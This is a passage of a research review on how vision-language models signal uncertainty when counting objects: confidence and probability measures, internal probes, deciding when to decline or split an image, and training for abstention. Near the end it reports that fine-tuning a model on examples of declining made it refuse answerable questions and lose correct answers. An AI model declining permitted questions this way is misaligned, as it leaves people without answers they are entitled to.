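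The switching in the baseball example is puzzling because the researchers sampled only from the smallest set of tokens that together held at least 90 percent of the probability. "Four" had a probability of 0.92, so it was the only token in that set, and every reply should have been "Four". The switching probably came from replies that put other words before the number.

When a model writes something before its count, sampling several replies is more informative than checking the probability of the final digit. A model that has just listed four players will give "4" a probability close to 1, because the number follows from the list. Another sample might list three players, a disagreement that the digit's probability does not show.

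*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compares such signals in 12 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for answers of different lengths, and the computation required relative to answering once.

| Signal | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
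| Stated confidence | 1× | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Spread of token probabilities, temperature 0.1 | 1× | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Spread of token probabilities, temperature 1 | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Differences in meaning among ten replies | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

For short answers, token probabilities did almost as well as sampling ten replies and took a fraction of the computation. Ten replies to a multiple-choice question contained only 1.4 to 2.3 different answers on average, so there was little variation to measure. None of the benchmarks was a dedicated counting test, but the result may also apply to counting because a count is a short answer.

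Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely token. Suppose a model gives "7" a probability of 0.5 and "8" a probability of 0.3 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the ratio between them to the tenth power, from 5:3 to about 165:1, and gives "7" a probability of more than 99 percent. The probabilities at the lower temperature therefore hide the model's uncertainty between the two numbers, which hasn't changed.

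Even the best signal, the differences among ten replies, missed many errors. Using it, the models could answer 51 percent of the short questions with no more than 20 percent of those answers wrong. They got 62 percent of all the short questions right, so a perfect signal would have let them answer up to about 77 percent within the same limit.

Mann and colleagues found a much larger advantage for self-consistency across sampled answers on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. The area under the ROC curve was 0.78 to 0.81 for self-consistency but only 0.53 to 0.55 for answer probability. The gap is surprising for one-word answers, but PaliGemma's answer probability reached 0.89 on a set of more general questions about photographs.

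Neither signal helps much when a model makes the same mistake every time. The models that counted four legs on five-legged animals gave the same answer in almost every run.

### Confidence that the words leave out

Kim and Moon found that answer probabilities, averaged over a kind of task, revealed more about a model's weaknesses than its stated predictions did. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, made a similar comparison for single answers. Two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, chose the dish shown in each of 100 food photographs from four options. The test used the original photographs and versions with six kinds of damage, each at three levels.

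Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87 and 90 percent in all 19 conditions. SmolVLM gave a usable percentage in only one of 15 trial attempts, so Ferdous measured only its answer probability. These are some of the results for Qwen2-VL, with the area under the ROC curve in the last two columns:

| Photographs | Wrong answers in 100 | Stated confidence | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
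| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Greatly reduced resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderately dark | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very dark | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The score of 0.92 for undamaged photographs is based on a single mistake, which had a lower answer probability than 92 percent of the right answers. The conditions with 7 to 13 mistakes are better evidence, and in them the answer probability was clearly the more useful signal.

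The model's answer probability gave little warning of its mistakes on the very dark photographs. Accuracy fell by 77 points compared with the undamaged photographs, but the average answer probability fell by only 6. The very dark photographs produced 78 wrong answers, more than the other 18 conditions combined (65). The paper's title therefore overstates how well the model's probabilities signal its mistakes.

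The same thing could happen in counting, which Ferdous did not test. A signal might be lower for the occasional wrong answer on photographs of five objects, yet barely fall on photographs of 50, where nearly every answer is wrong.

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) found a similar gap when comparing model sizes and numerical precisions. In three model versions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.56, 0.61 and 0.69 for stated confidence, and 0.95, 0.80 and 0.98 for answer probability. The study averaged probabilities over the answer alone. Including the digits of the stated percentage would have mixed the two signals being compared.

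### Three claims about what a model contains

Answer probabilities come from the last step of a model's computation. To look for information in earlier steps, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict something, such as the true object count, from the values a model computes at one of its layers. Training a probe does not change the model.

Researchers have used probes and related methods to support three claims that are easy to confuse:

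- **The right count can be decoded.** A probe recovers the true number even when the model answers with another one.
- **An error signal can be decoded.** A probe predicts whether the answer will be wrong.
- **The model uses the error signal.** The signal affects what the model says or does, for instance by lowering its stated confidence.

A model could represent the correct count internally, or represent that its answer is wrong, without expressing any doubt. For example, its layers might encode both the correct count of 12 and a sign that "10" is wrong, and it could still answer "10" with complete assurance.

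A successful probe shows only that a layer's values correlate with the number of objects or with mistakes. To show that those values affect the answer, researchers have to change them and see whether the answer changes.

### Is the right count there?

Pang and colleagues, who tested models on Go boards, first trained a very small model to count letters in text up to 99 but stones in images only up to 49. It counted both perfectly within those limits. With 50 or more stones, its accuracy on images fell to zero, although it could still count 50 to 99 letters.

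Pang and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether each visual token contained a black stone, then added up the detections. This "hidden number" matched the true count up to 120 stones. They repeated the test on Qwen3-VL-32B using smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. The accuracy of the model's answers dropped after five stones and was close to zero by 15, but the hidden number was off by less than 0.1 on average. They conclude that the models detect the objects but fail at attaching a number word to the quantity.

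The hidden number is weaker evidence than its name suggests. The probe shows that the model registers each stone, but not that it ever forms a total, because the researchers did the adding. An ordinary image file would pass the same test, since a simple program could check the colour at each point of the board and count the black points.

A comparison task provides better evidence of an internal total. The small model had to say whether an image and a string of text contained the same number of items. With 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, even though it could not name any number in that range correctly. It must have combined information from the whole board, but a rough estimate might have been enough if the unequal pairs differed widely.

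Pang and colleagues also tested cause and effect in the small model by hiding the tokens for some of the stones on boards with up to 49. When they hid the tokens for one, two or three stones, the answer almost always fell by exactly that number. When they hid those for five, it fell by exactly five about three quarters of the time. The model's count therefore depends on these tokens, at least where it counts correctly.

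The result may not carry over to Qwen3-VL, because the two models failed differently. When the count exceeded its limit, the small model mostly answered 49, gave a small number such as 5 or 6, or wrote nothing. None of its training images was paired with a number above 49, so it is unsurprising that it couldn't give one. Qwen3-VL's wrong answers were scattered widely around the true count, as they would be if it were estimating.

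Fu and colleagues probed every layer of seven models for the count, using NumerosityVLM's images of 1 to 100 objects. They found information about number early in the vision encoder, in strong and weak models alike. This information stayed well organized through the language model in the four stronger models, which chose the right number for 71 to 84 percent of the images, but deteriorated towards the output in the three weaker ones.

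This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and the information may be coarser than a count. Their probes chose among 12 numbers, the largest of which were 29, 46, 74 and 100, and telling 46 objects from 74 takes far less precision than telling 46 from 47. The probes also learned from coloured dots of a fixed size, so the total coloured area grew with the number, and a probe could have measured that area instead. Training a probe on NumerosityVLM's other images, where the total area stays the same, would help to rule that out.

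Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, relied more on interventions. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of one to nine simple shapes and replaced the internal values for one picture with those from another that had a different number of shapes. They measured the effect as

causal influence = ½ × (rise in probability of the new number + fall in probability of the old number)

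The score is about zero if the replacement has no effect and 1 if it completely switches the answer. Replacing the values for the image gave a score of 0.57, and replacing those for the question gave 0.03. The information that determines the answer is therefore in the model's processing of the image.

Hasani and colleagues tested what a particular part of the image contributes by copying its values into a blank slot in a new counting prompt, a method they call CountScope. Its advantage over a probe is that the model itself has to extract the number, so the information must be in a form the model can use.

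In lists of repeated words, the model's internal values for each word encoded its position. The values for the first word indicated "1", those for the second "2", and so on up to nine, nearly always with a probability above 0.8. The count was less distinct in images. The values for the fifth shape gave "5" a probability of 0.76, but those for the fourth gave "4" only 0.34 and "5" 0.49. The vision-language models became less sensitive to number beyond five shapes, while text models stayed sensitive up to ten words.

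Some information about the total was stored in the background, where there were no objects. In the largest images tested, the background gave the correct total a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for the shapes. This is another reason not to equate the sum of detected stones with the number a model uses.

Hasani and colleagues averaged their results over all the images, so the results show where in the model a count is found, but not whether the correct count is still present when the model answers wrongly. El-Shangiti and colleagues came closer to testing this by training probes on four models (InternVL2-1B and 4B, and Qwen3-VL-2B and 8B), using drawings of one to nine shapes. They trained one set of probes to predict the true count and another to predict the model's own answer.

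Most types of probe recovered the true count with an F1 score above 80 percent. F1 combines the accuracy of a classifier's positive predictions with the share of positive cases it finds. It should be close to plain accuracy here because each number appeared equally often. InternVL2-1B counted only 26 of every 100 drawings correctly. A probe that was right on 80 of every 100 must therefore have recovered the right number for at least 54 of the 74 that the model got wrong, or 73 percent.

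That is good evidence that the right count can be decoded from simple drawings. But the shapes had a fixed size, so the probes could again have used coloured area instead of number, and they were trained on hundreds of labelled examples.

El-Shangiti and colleagues also found that the true count was easiest to decode in earlier layers and the model's answer near the end. Probes for the count and probes for the answer mostly used different directions in the model's internal space, and the researchers conclude that the count is present but misaligned with the answer. The mismatch was smaller for linear probes than for the other types. Two probes that learn the same thing from different starting points can also use different directions, so measuring their overlap would show how much of the mismatch comes from the model.

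### Can a probe recognize a wrong count?

Detecting that a yes-or-no answer is wrong also identifies the right answer, because only one alternative remains. On Mann and colleagues' questions about whether an object was present, a probe on a single layer separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 for LLaVA, 0.97 for Qwen2-VL and 0.74 for PaliGemma. In counting, by contrast, a model could contain a signal that "10" is wrong but no information about whether the right number is 9 or 14.

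El-Shangiti and colleagues trained detectors for wrong counts, which had F1 scores above 90 percent for InternVL2-1B and lower scores for the Qwen models. These scores are hard to compare across models because they depend on how often each model is wrong. InternVL2-1B was wrong on 74 percent of the drawings. If F1 treats mistakes as the cases to find, a detector that flagged every answer would score 85 percent for that model. The same detector would score 30 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, which was wrong on about 18 percent.

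A detector could also score well just by recognizing large sets. El-Shangiti and colleagues raise this problem for detectors that read the vision encoder, which also scored well, and attribute their success to a link between crowded pictures and mistakes. The detectors in the language model learned from the same pictures, so the objection could apply to them too. The solution is to hold the number constant, as Balcı and Duyan did with people. Among drawings of exactly seven shapes, a real error detector should still flag the ones that the model miscounts.

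The detectors proved useful. El-Shangiti and colleagues had each model answer once, then asked it again only if the detector flagged the answer, this time telling the model that its answer was definitely wrong. The table shows average accuracy on the four sets of drawings. For the random choice, they asked again about randomly chosen drawings, as many as the detector had flagged.

| Model | One answer | Ask again about everything | Ask again about a random choice | Ask again when flagged |
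|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 26.0% | 26.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| InternVL2-4B | 39.3% | 46.8% | 44.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68.7% | 69.4% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.3% | 87.1% | 83.9% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, using the detector to choose which drawings to ask about again took fewer questions but was no more accurate than asking twice about every drawing. For InternVL2-1B, asking twice about every drawing barely helped, because the model changed right answers as well as wrong ones. Using the detector preserved most of the right answers.

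InternVL2-1B's improvement does not show that the second question revealed a hidden count. The model corrected about 11 percent of the mistakes that the detector flagged, while random guessing among the eight numbers other than its first answer would correct 12.5 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected about 37 percent, which is clearly better than random guessing, though a model that is usually off by one could reach that rate by switching to a neighbouring number.

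In the same study, the researchers also compared the detector with answer probabilities for counting. Using InternVL2-1B and a different second prompt, they asked the model again either when the detector flagged an answer or when the probabilities were widely spread. Using the detector raised accuracy by 5 to 16 points on the four sets of drawings. Using the spread of probabilities raised it on two sets and lowered it on the other two, for an average gain of less than 1 point. So for this small model, earlier layers contained a more useful warning than the output, even if it partly reflected the size of the set.

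### Does the model use the signal?

In these experiments, the researchers' program, not the model, acted on the detector's output. The model had the same internal values when it first answered, but it still gave the wrong number.

El-Shangiti and colleagues pushed the internal values of one model, InternVL2-1B, away from the number it had given and towards the right one, along directions that their probe had learned. Accuracy rose from about 27 to 46 percent on the most varied drawings and by 6 to 8 percentage points on two other sets. Pushing in random directions did not improve accuracy.

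This is causal evidence that those directions influence the answer. But the researchers used the right answer to choose each push, so the improvement does not show that the model had that answer available. Pushing towards a wrong number might have moved the answer to that number just as easily. The experiment also changed only the count, not the error signal.

Other results show that a probe can easily find information a model does not use. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) studied six text models as they counted items in text. A probe could read the count at the last token of the prompt, but changing the count there did not change the answer. Shifting the count at every item, from the middle layers onward, moved the answer in three of the models, but by only 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift. It had no effect in the other three.

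Mann and colleagues switched off the five units in LLaVA that their probe relied on most to predict mistakes. The model then gave four fewer right answers out of 200, while switching off five random units caused no loss. In Qwen2-VL, switching off the ten most predictive units made no difference. If such units monitored the answer, switching them off should change the model's confidence, but the experiment measured only accuracy. A small loss of accuracy suggests that the units help to produce the answer rather than check it.

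Users would most want an error signal to appear in the model's stated confidence, but there is evidence that this confidence often doesn't depend on the earlier part of a reply. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang and colleagues also ran their replacement test on the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. Swapping in a different image description left the model's confidence nearly unchanged in 64 to 73 percent of comparisons, and in 70 to 79 percent after calibration training. The test changed the model's words but not its internal values, so a hidden signal could still have had some influence on its confidence.

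Some uncertainty does reach the output, as when repeated samples disagree or when one model accepted a widening range of counts in yes-or-no questions. Researchers could test directly whether the internal error signal affects stated confidence by changing that signal. They could find the direction in the model's activations that best predicts a miscount among pictures with the same number of objects, strengthen it while the model processes a picture it counts correctly, and ask how confident the model is. If the signal does affect stated confidence, that confidence should fall even though the picture has not changed.

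## Declining to count or changing method

When a model detects that a counting task exceeds its ability, it can decline, give a rough estimate, or switch to a slower method such as zooming in on parts of the picture. The best choice depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and declining scores 0. A model with a chance p of being right can expect this many points from answering:

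p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

The result is positive only if p is above 0.75, so the model should answer when it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right and otherwise decline.

A model that believes it is right 87 percent of the time on every picture expects 0.48 points per question, so it always answers. If its accuracy on dense sets is really 30 percent, it loses 1.8 points per question there. This invented example adds a slower method that costs 0.2 points to use:

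| Choice | Small sets | Dense sets |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 95% right, +0.80 | 30% right, −1.80 |
| Use the slower method | 97% right, +0.68 | 90% right, +0.40 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The model should answer at once on small sets and switch to a slower method on dense ones, or decline them if it has no such method. This doesn't require perfect calibration, since a model that estimates its accuracy at 50 percent when it is actually 30 still makes the right choice. But a model whose confidence falls only from 95 to 80 percent on dense sets will keep answering.

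In every size group, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted at most 70 percent of the dense photographs correctly, so under these payoffs it should not give an exact count for any of them. An estimate could still be worth giving. If the user awards the same points for an answer within 20 percent of the truth, the observer with a 15 percent spread, who is that close 82 percent of the time, earns 0.28 points on average.

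### Does confidence affect the decision to decline?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this on text models. They had GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, then gave it the same questions with an extra option to decline. The second time, they warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

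GPT-4o declined 56.6 percent of the questions. It declined more often when its first-round confidence had been lower, and it was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77 percent. That is close to the 75 percent rule, but the researchers did not give it the payoffs behind that rule. They had also rescaled its answer probabilities to match its accuracy on other questions, so the model would not necessarily state 77 percent as its confidence.

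The change was gradual, which made the decisions much less effective. GPT-4o was right on 69 percent of the questions it chose to answer. If its answers had stayed the same as in the first round, where its accuracy was 63.7 percent, it would also have been right on about 60 percent of the questions it declined. With the payoffs above, the option to decline would have improved its score from −0.45 to −0.10 per question, which is still worse than declining every question.

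The researchers also directly strengthened and weakened an internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B, which moved the share of declined questions between 7.0 and 66.5 percent. This is causal evidence that an internal signal can control whether a model declines. However, they had built the signal by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to declining with questions where it barely did, so the signal may partly represent the choice to decline as well as confidence in the answer.

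The wording of the instructions also mattered. The researchers gave Gemma the prompt that had worked for GPT-4o, which told the model to decline if its confidence was below a given threshold. Gemma declined fewer than 5 percent of questions at thresholds below 80 percent. It followed the instruction only after the researchers had tried 20 other wordings.

### Declining as fog thickens

In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) recorded when five small models' accuracy, confidence and willingness to answer changed as fog thickened. A counting test would need the same comparison, with more objects instead of thicker fog. They added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs, halving the visibility step by step from 250 metres to about 2. The models had to identify one object, marked by a red box, from four options.

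For each signal, they found the visibility at which it had moved halfway from its value on the clear photographs to its limit, which was chance for accuracy and confidence and 100 percent for declining. They compared the halfway points as

W = log₁₀(halfway visibility for accuracy / halfway visibility for the other signal)

A positive W means that the model's accuracy falls before the other signal changes. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy had fallen halfway at 12.4 metres, but its confidence had not done so even at 1.95 metres, so W was at least 0.80. When the model could choose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", declining to answer reached its halfway point at about 14 metres, slightly before accuracy did, so W was −0.06.

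These are the results at 7.8 metres, where accuracy was already low:

| Model | Accuracy | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31% | 68% | 92% | 97% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36% | 82% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41% | 85% | 72% | 95% | 88% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28% | 39% | none usable | 100% | 99% |

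Four of the models declined to count at about the right visibility while their stated confidence stayed high, so asking only for a confidence percentage would have missed the better signal. Unlike these four, SmolVLM2 also chose "too unclear" for 96 percent of the clear photographs.

The same four models also had to say whether the box contained a named object, and could answer "yes", "no" or "too unclear". At 7.8 metres, they chose "too unclear" at most 10 percent of the time. As the fog thickened, they increasingly answered "no". The option to decline therefore helped in one question format, but the models rarely used it in another.

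The difficulty in this experiment came from fog, not from the number of objects, since every question was about a single object. The models could choose "too unclear" just by noticing the fog, a cue that is missing from a sharp photograph of 60 blueberries. They also reached their limits at similar points, between 12.1 and 15.9 metres, so the experiment gives little evidence of whether each model based its choice on its own limit.

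### Missing evidence is different from too many objects

Most studies of abstention test whether a model declines to answer when a question has no supportable answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste made such questions by hiding parts of images, altering numbers or adding contradictions. These questions, too, differ from ones that are hard because there are many objects to count. A photograph of 60 apples contains the answer, even if a particular model cannot find it.

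They tested three models under several conditions. The table covers their 553 questions based on university subjects, about half of them unanswerable. In each cell, the first number is the share of answerable questions the model got right, and the second is the share of unanswerable ones it declined.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that stresses the cost of errors | Second agent checks the answer |
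|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% / 1% | 60% / 42% | 38% / 83% |
| GPT-5 | 68% / 5% | 62% / 37% | 54% / 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50% / 4% | 47% / 18% | 36% / 56% |

With an ordinary prompt, the models almost never declined. Stating the consequences of errors made them decline much more often and lost few right answers. This suggests that they rarely declined partly because they do not treat a mistake as worse than no answer by default. The checking agent made Claude decline most of the unanswerable questions but, judging from the overall figures, also about half of the answerable ones.

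Counting questions on satellite images show the opposite problem. *GeoScope* examined a benchmark in which one option reads that the image does not show the number. That option is correct for only 5 of 1,226 questions, but four models chose it for 18 to 57 percent of the test questions. The researchers also scored each model after removing the option, which makes it possible to estimate how well the model would have done on the questions it had declined:

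| Model | Chose "not shown" | Right when it gave a number | Right on the declined questions, if forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57% | 33% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45% | 34% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35% | 39% | 29% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 18% | 39% | 31% |

(The last two columns are approximate and come from the published totals.)

Guessing among the four numbers would be right 25 percent of the time. All four models did worse on the questions they had declined than on the others, but by only 3 to 10 points, so their choices carried some information. They may also have declined because the objects were too small to see after the large images were shrunk, not because there were too many.

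*LVLM-Count* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Ghofrani and Fountoulakis, 2024) contains the clearest sign of models declining because of set size, though only in a passing remark. It mentions that models sometimes refuse to count the objects in very full images and give the large number as their reason. This resembles GPT-4V's refusal to count a flock of birds. The researchers do not report how often models refused or at what number of objects the refusals began. When a model refused, their program asked it for its closest estimate.

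There appears to be no published test that increases the number of objects step by step, lets a model decline to answer, and compares the number at which it starts declining with the number at which its accuracy falls sharply. Such a test could use models with very different counting limits, to see whether each starts declining near its own.

### Who decides to split the picture?

Some systems get better counts by dividing a crowded image into parts and adding up the results. *GeoScope* uses a fixed rule to decide when to split. It first tested eight open models on satellite photographs and found that most undercounted beyond about five objects. Its program therefore accepts a count of five or fewer and splits the view, usually into four parts, if the count is higher. It repeats this on each part until the parts reach a minimum size. It also splits a view with a count of zero if it had to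 shrink the image, in case the objects were too small to see.

*GeoScope* explains the benefit with a formula for a model's average answer when a view contains n objects:

average answer = a × n^γ

For Qwen3-VL-8B, a was 1.36 and γ was 0.76. The formula predicts an answer of about 19 for 32 objects in one view. If a split puts eight objects in each of four parts, the formula predicts 6.6 for each part, or about 26 in total. Those parts are still over the limit, so the program splits them again.

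Splitting every image would be a mistake, because models often report one or two objects in an empty part. With one to five objects in view, counts from a fixed grid of 16 parts averaged more than twice the true number, while counts from the conditional rule were 15 percent too low. Over all the crops in that comparison, the typical error was 50 percent with one view, 30 percent with the grid and 33 percent with the rule. Compared with always splitting, knowing when to switch therefore helps mainly with small counts.

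The gain in accuracy depends on the benchmark. On one test that gives partial credit for close counts, the full system raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 23.7 to 40.5, and splitting accounted for 15.6 of the 16.8 points gained. On the benchmark with the "not shown" option, accuracy rose from 25.2 to 36.6 percent, but removing that option alone raised it to 35.5 percent.

The program controls when to switch methods. It uses the model's counts but not its confidence, so it accepts an answer of five even when the view contains twelve objects. The threshold of five is the same for every model. InternVL3.5-8B began to undercount substantially only above 40 objects, but raising its threshold to 40 improved one counting score by 1.8 points and lowered another by 1.9.

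*LVLM-Count* leaves even less to the model. A separate detector finds likely objects, another program outlines them, and a clustering rule determines where to cut the image. The cuts go around the outlines so that no object is split. The model then counts the objects in each part. On FSC-147, the collection of dense photographs, this lowered GPT-4o's average error from 25.6 to 17.9 objects and Gemma 3 27B's from 30.6 to 20.3.

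A specialized counting program did even better on those photographs, with an average error of 10.1. But on pictures filled with similar emoji, its average error was 143, compared with 16.6 for GPT-4o with splitting. A model choosing its own method would need to judge the kind of picture as well as the number of objects.

Switching methods only when there is a sign of trouble is not always worthwhile. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) compared zooming in on every item with zooming in only after a disagreement. Zooming every time was cheaper. It was also more accurate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8, and about as accurate for GPT-6.1. Here too, the researchers set the rule for when to zoom.

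### Do models work harder on larger sets?

If a model detects that a set is too large to count at a glance, it might zoom in or write code more often as the number of objects rises. No 2026 study appears to report how often models choose these methods at each set size. Jia and colleagues gave models tools for marking and enlarging the picture, but their published results break down tool use by model and condition, not by number of objects.

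They do report how much hidden reasoning models used when asked for a single number. These are the medians, in tokens:

| Model | All images | Images with 40 or more dots |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 1,894 | 4,288 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 1,744 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 480 | 1,720 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 482 | 1,294 |
| GPT-5 mini | 128 | 352 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 248 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 122 | 120 |

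The two Qwen models used none in either case. Six of the nine models did more work on large sets without being told to. This is the best available evidence that models change how they count as sets grow, although the first column includes photographs as well as dots.

The extra work is weaker evidence that models recognize a limit, because listing 50 objects takes more words than listing five whether or not a model recognizes one. Models also don't always do more work when counting is harder for them. Flash-Lite's counting range was only 7 dots, but it used no more reasoning on large sets than on the images as a whole. When Gemini 3.7 Flash added up rough estimates for 80 or more dots, it still gave a single exact number, though "about 100" would have been more useful to a user.

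### Training models to decline

Whether a model learns to decline tasks it cannot do depends on how training rewards its responses to hard questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains text models, gives 1 point for a right answer to an answerable question, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". Under this scheme, a model asked to count 60 apples should always guess, even with no chance of being right. It earns points for declining only if the question has no answer.

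*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scheme that suits counting better. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1, and "I don't know" earns an adjustable amount r. Answering is worthwhile when

p > (1 + r) / 2

Setting r to 0.5 gives a threshold of 75 percent, as in the counting example. The reward depends on whether this particular model answers correctly, so training with it can teach the model to decline questions that have an answer but are too hard for it.

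*HumblePRM* (2026) compared rewarding a model only for its final answer with rewarding it for each step of its reasoning. On 931 ambiguous images, the original model declined to answer for lack of visual evidence 48.7 percent of the time. Rewarding only the final answer barely changed this rate (48.3 percent), but rewarding each step raised it to 61.6 percent. A similar method might teach a model to act on signs that it has lost track of a count, but the images in this test were ambiguous rather than crowded.

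Training can also make a model too cautious. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on examples of declining. This raised the share of unanswerable multiple-choice questions it declined from 54.6 to 87.5 percent, but the model lost 140 of its previously correct answers on 5,626 answerable questions. Zhang also tested a separate classifier that overruled the model's answers. With its default threshold, the classifier reached 92.2 percent but lost 298 correct answers. When Zhang set the threshold to limit such losses, it reached 74.1 percent and lost only 8.

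Similar training for counting would need pictures with many different numbers of objects, and rewards based on the model's own errors. It would also need testing on new kinds of pictures, because a model trained on dots might just learn to decline above seven objects, and would still miscount the legs of a five-legged puma.
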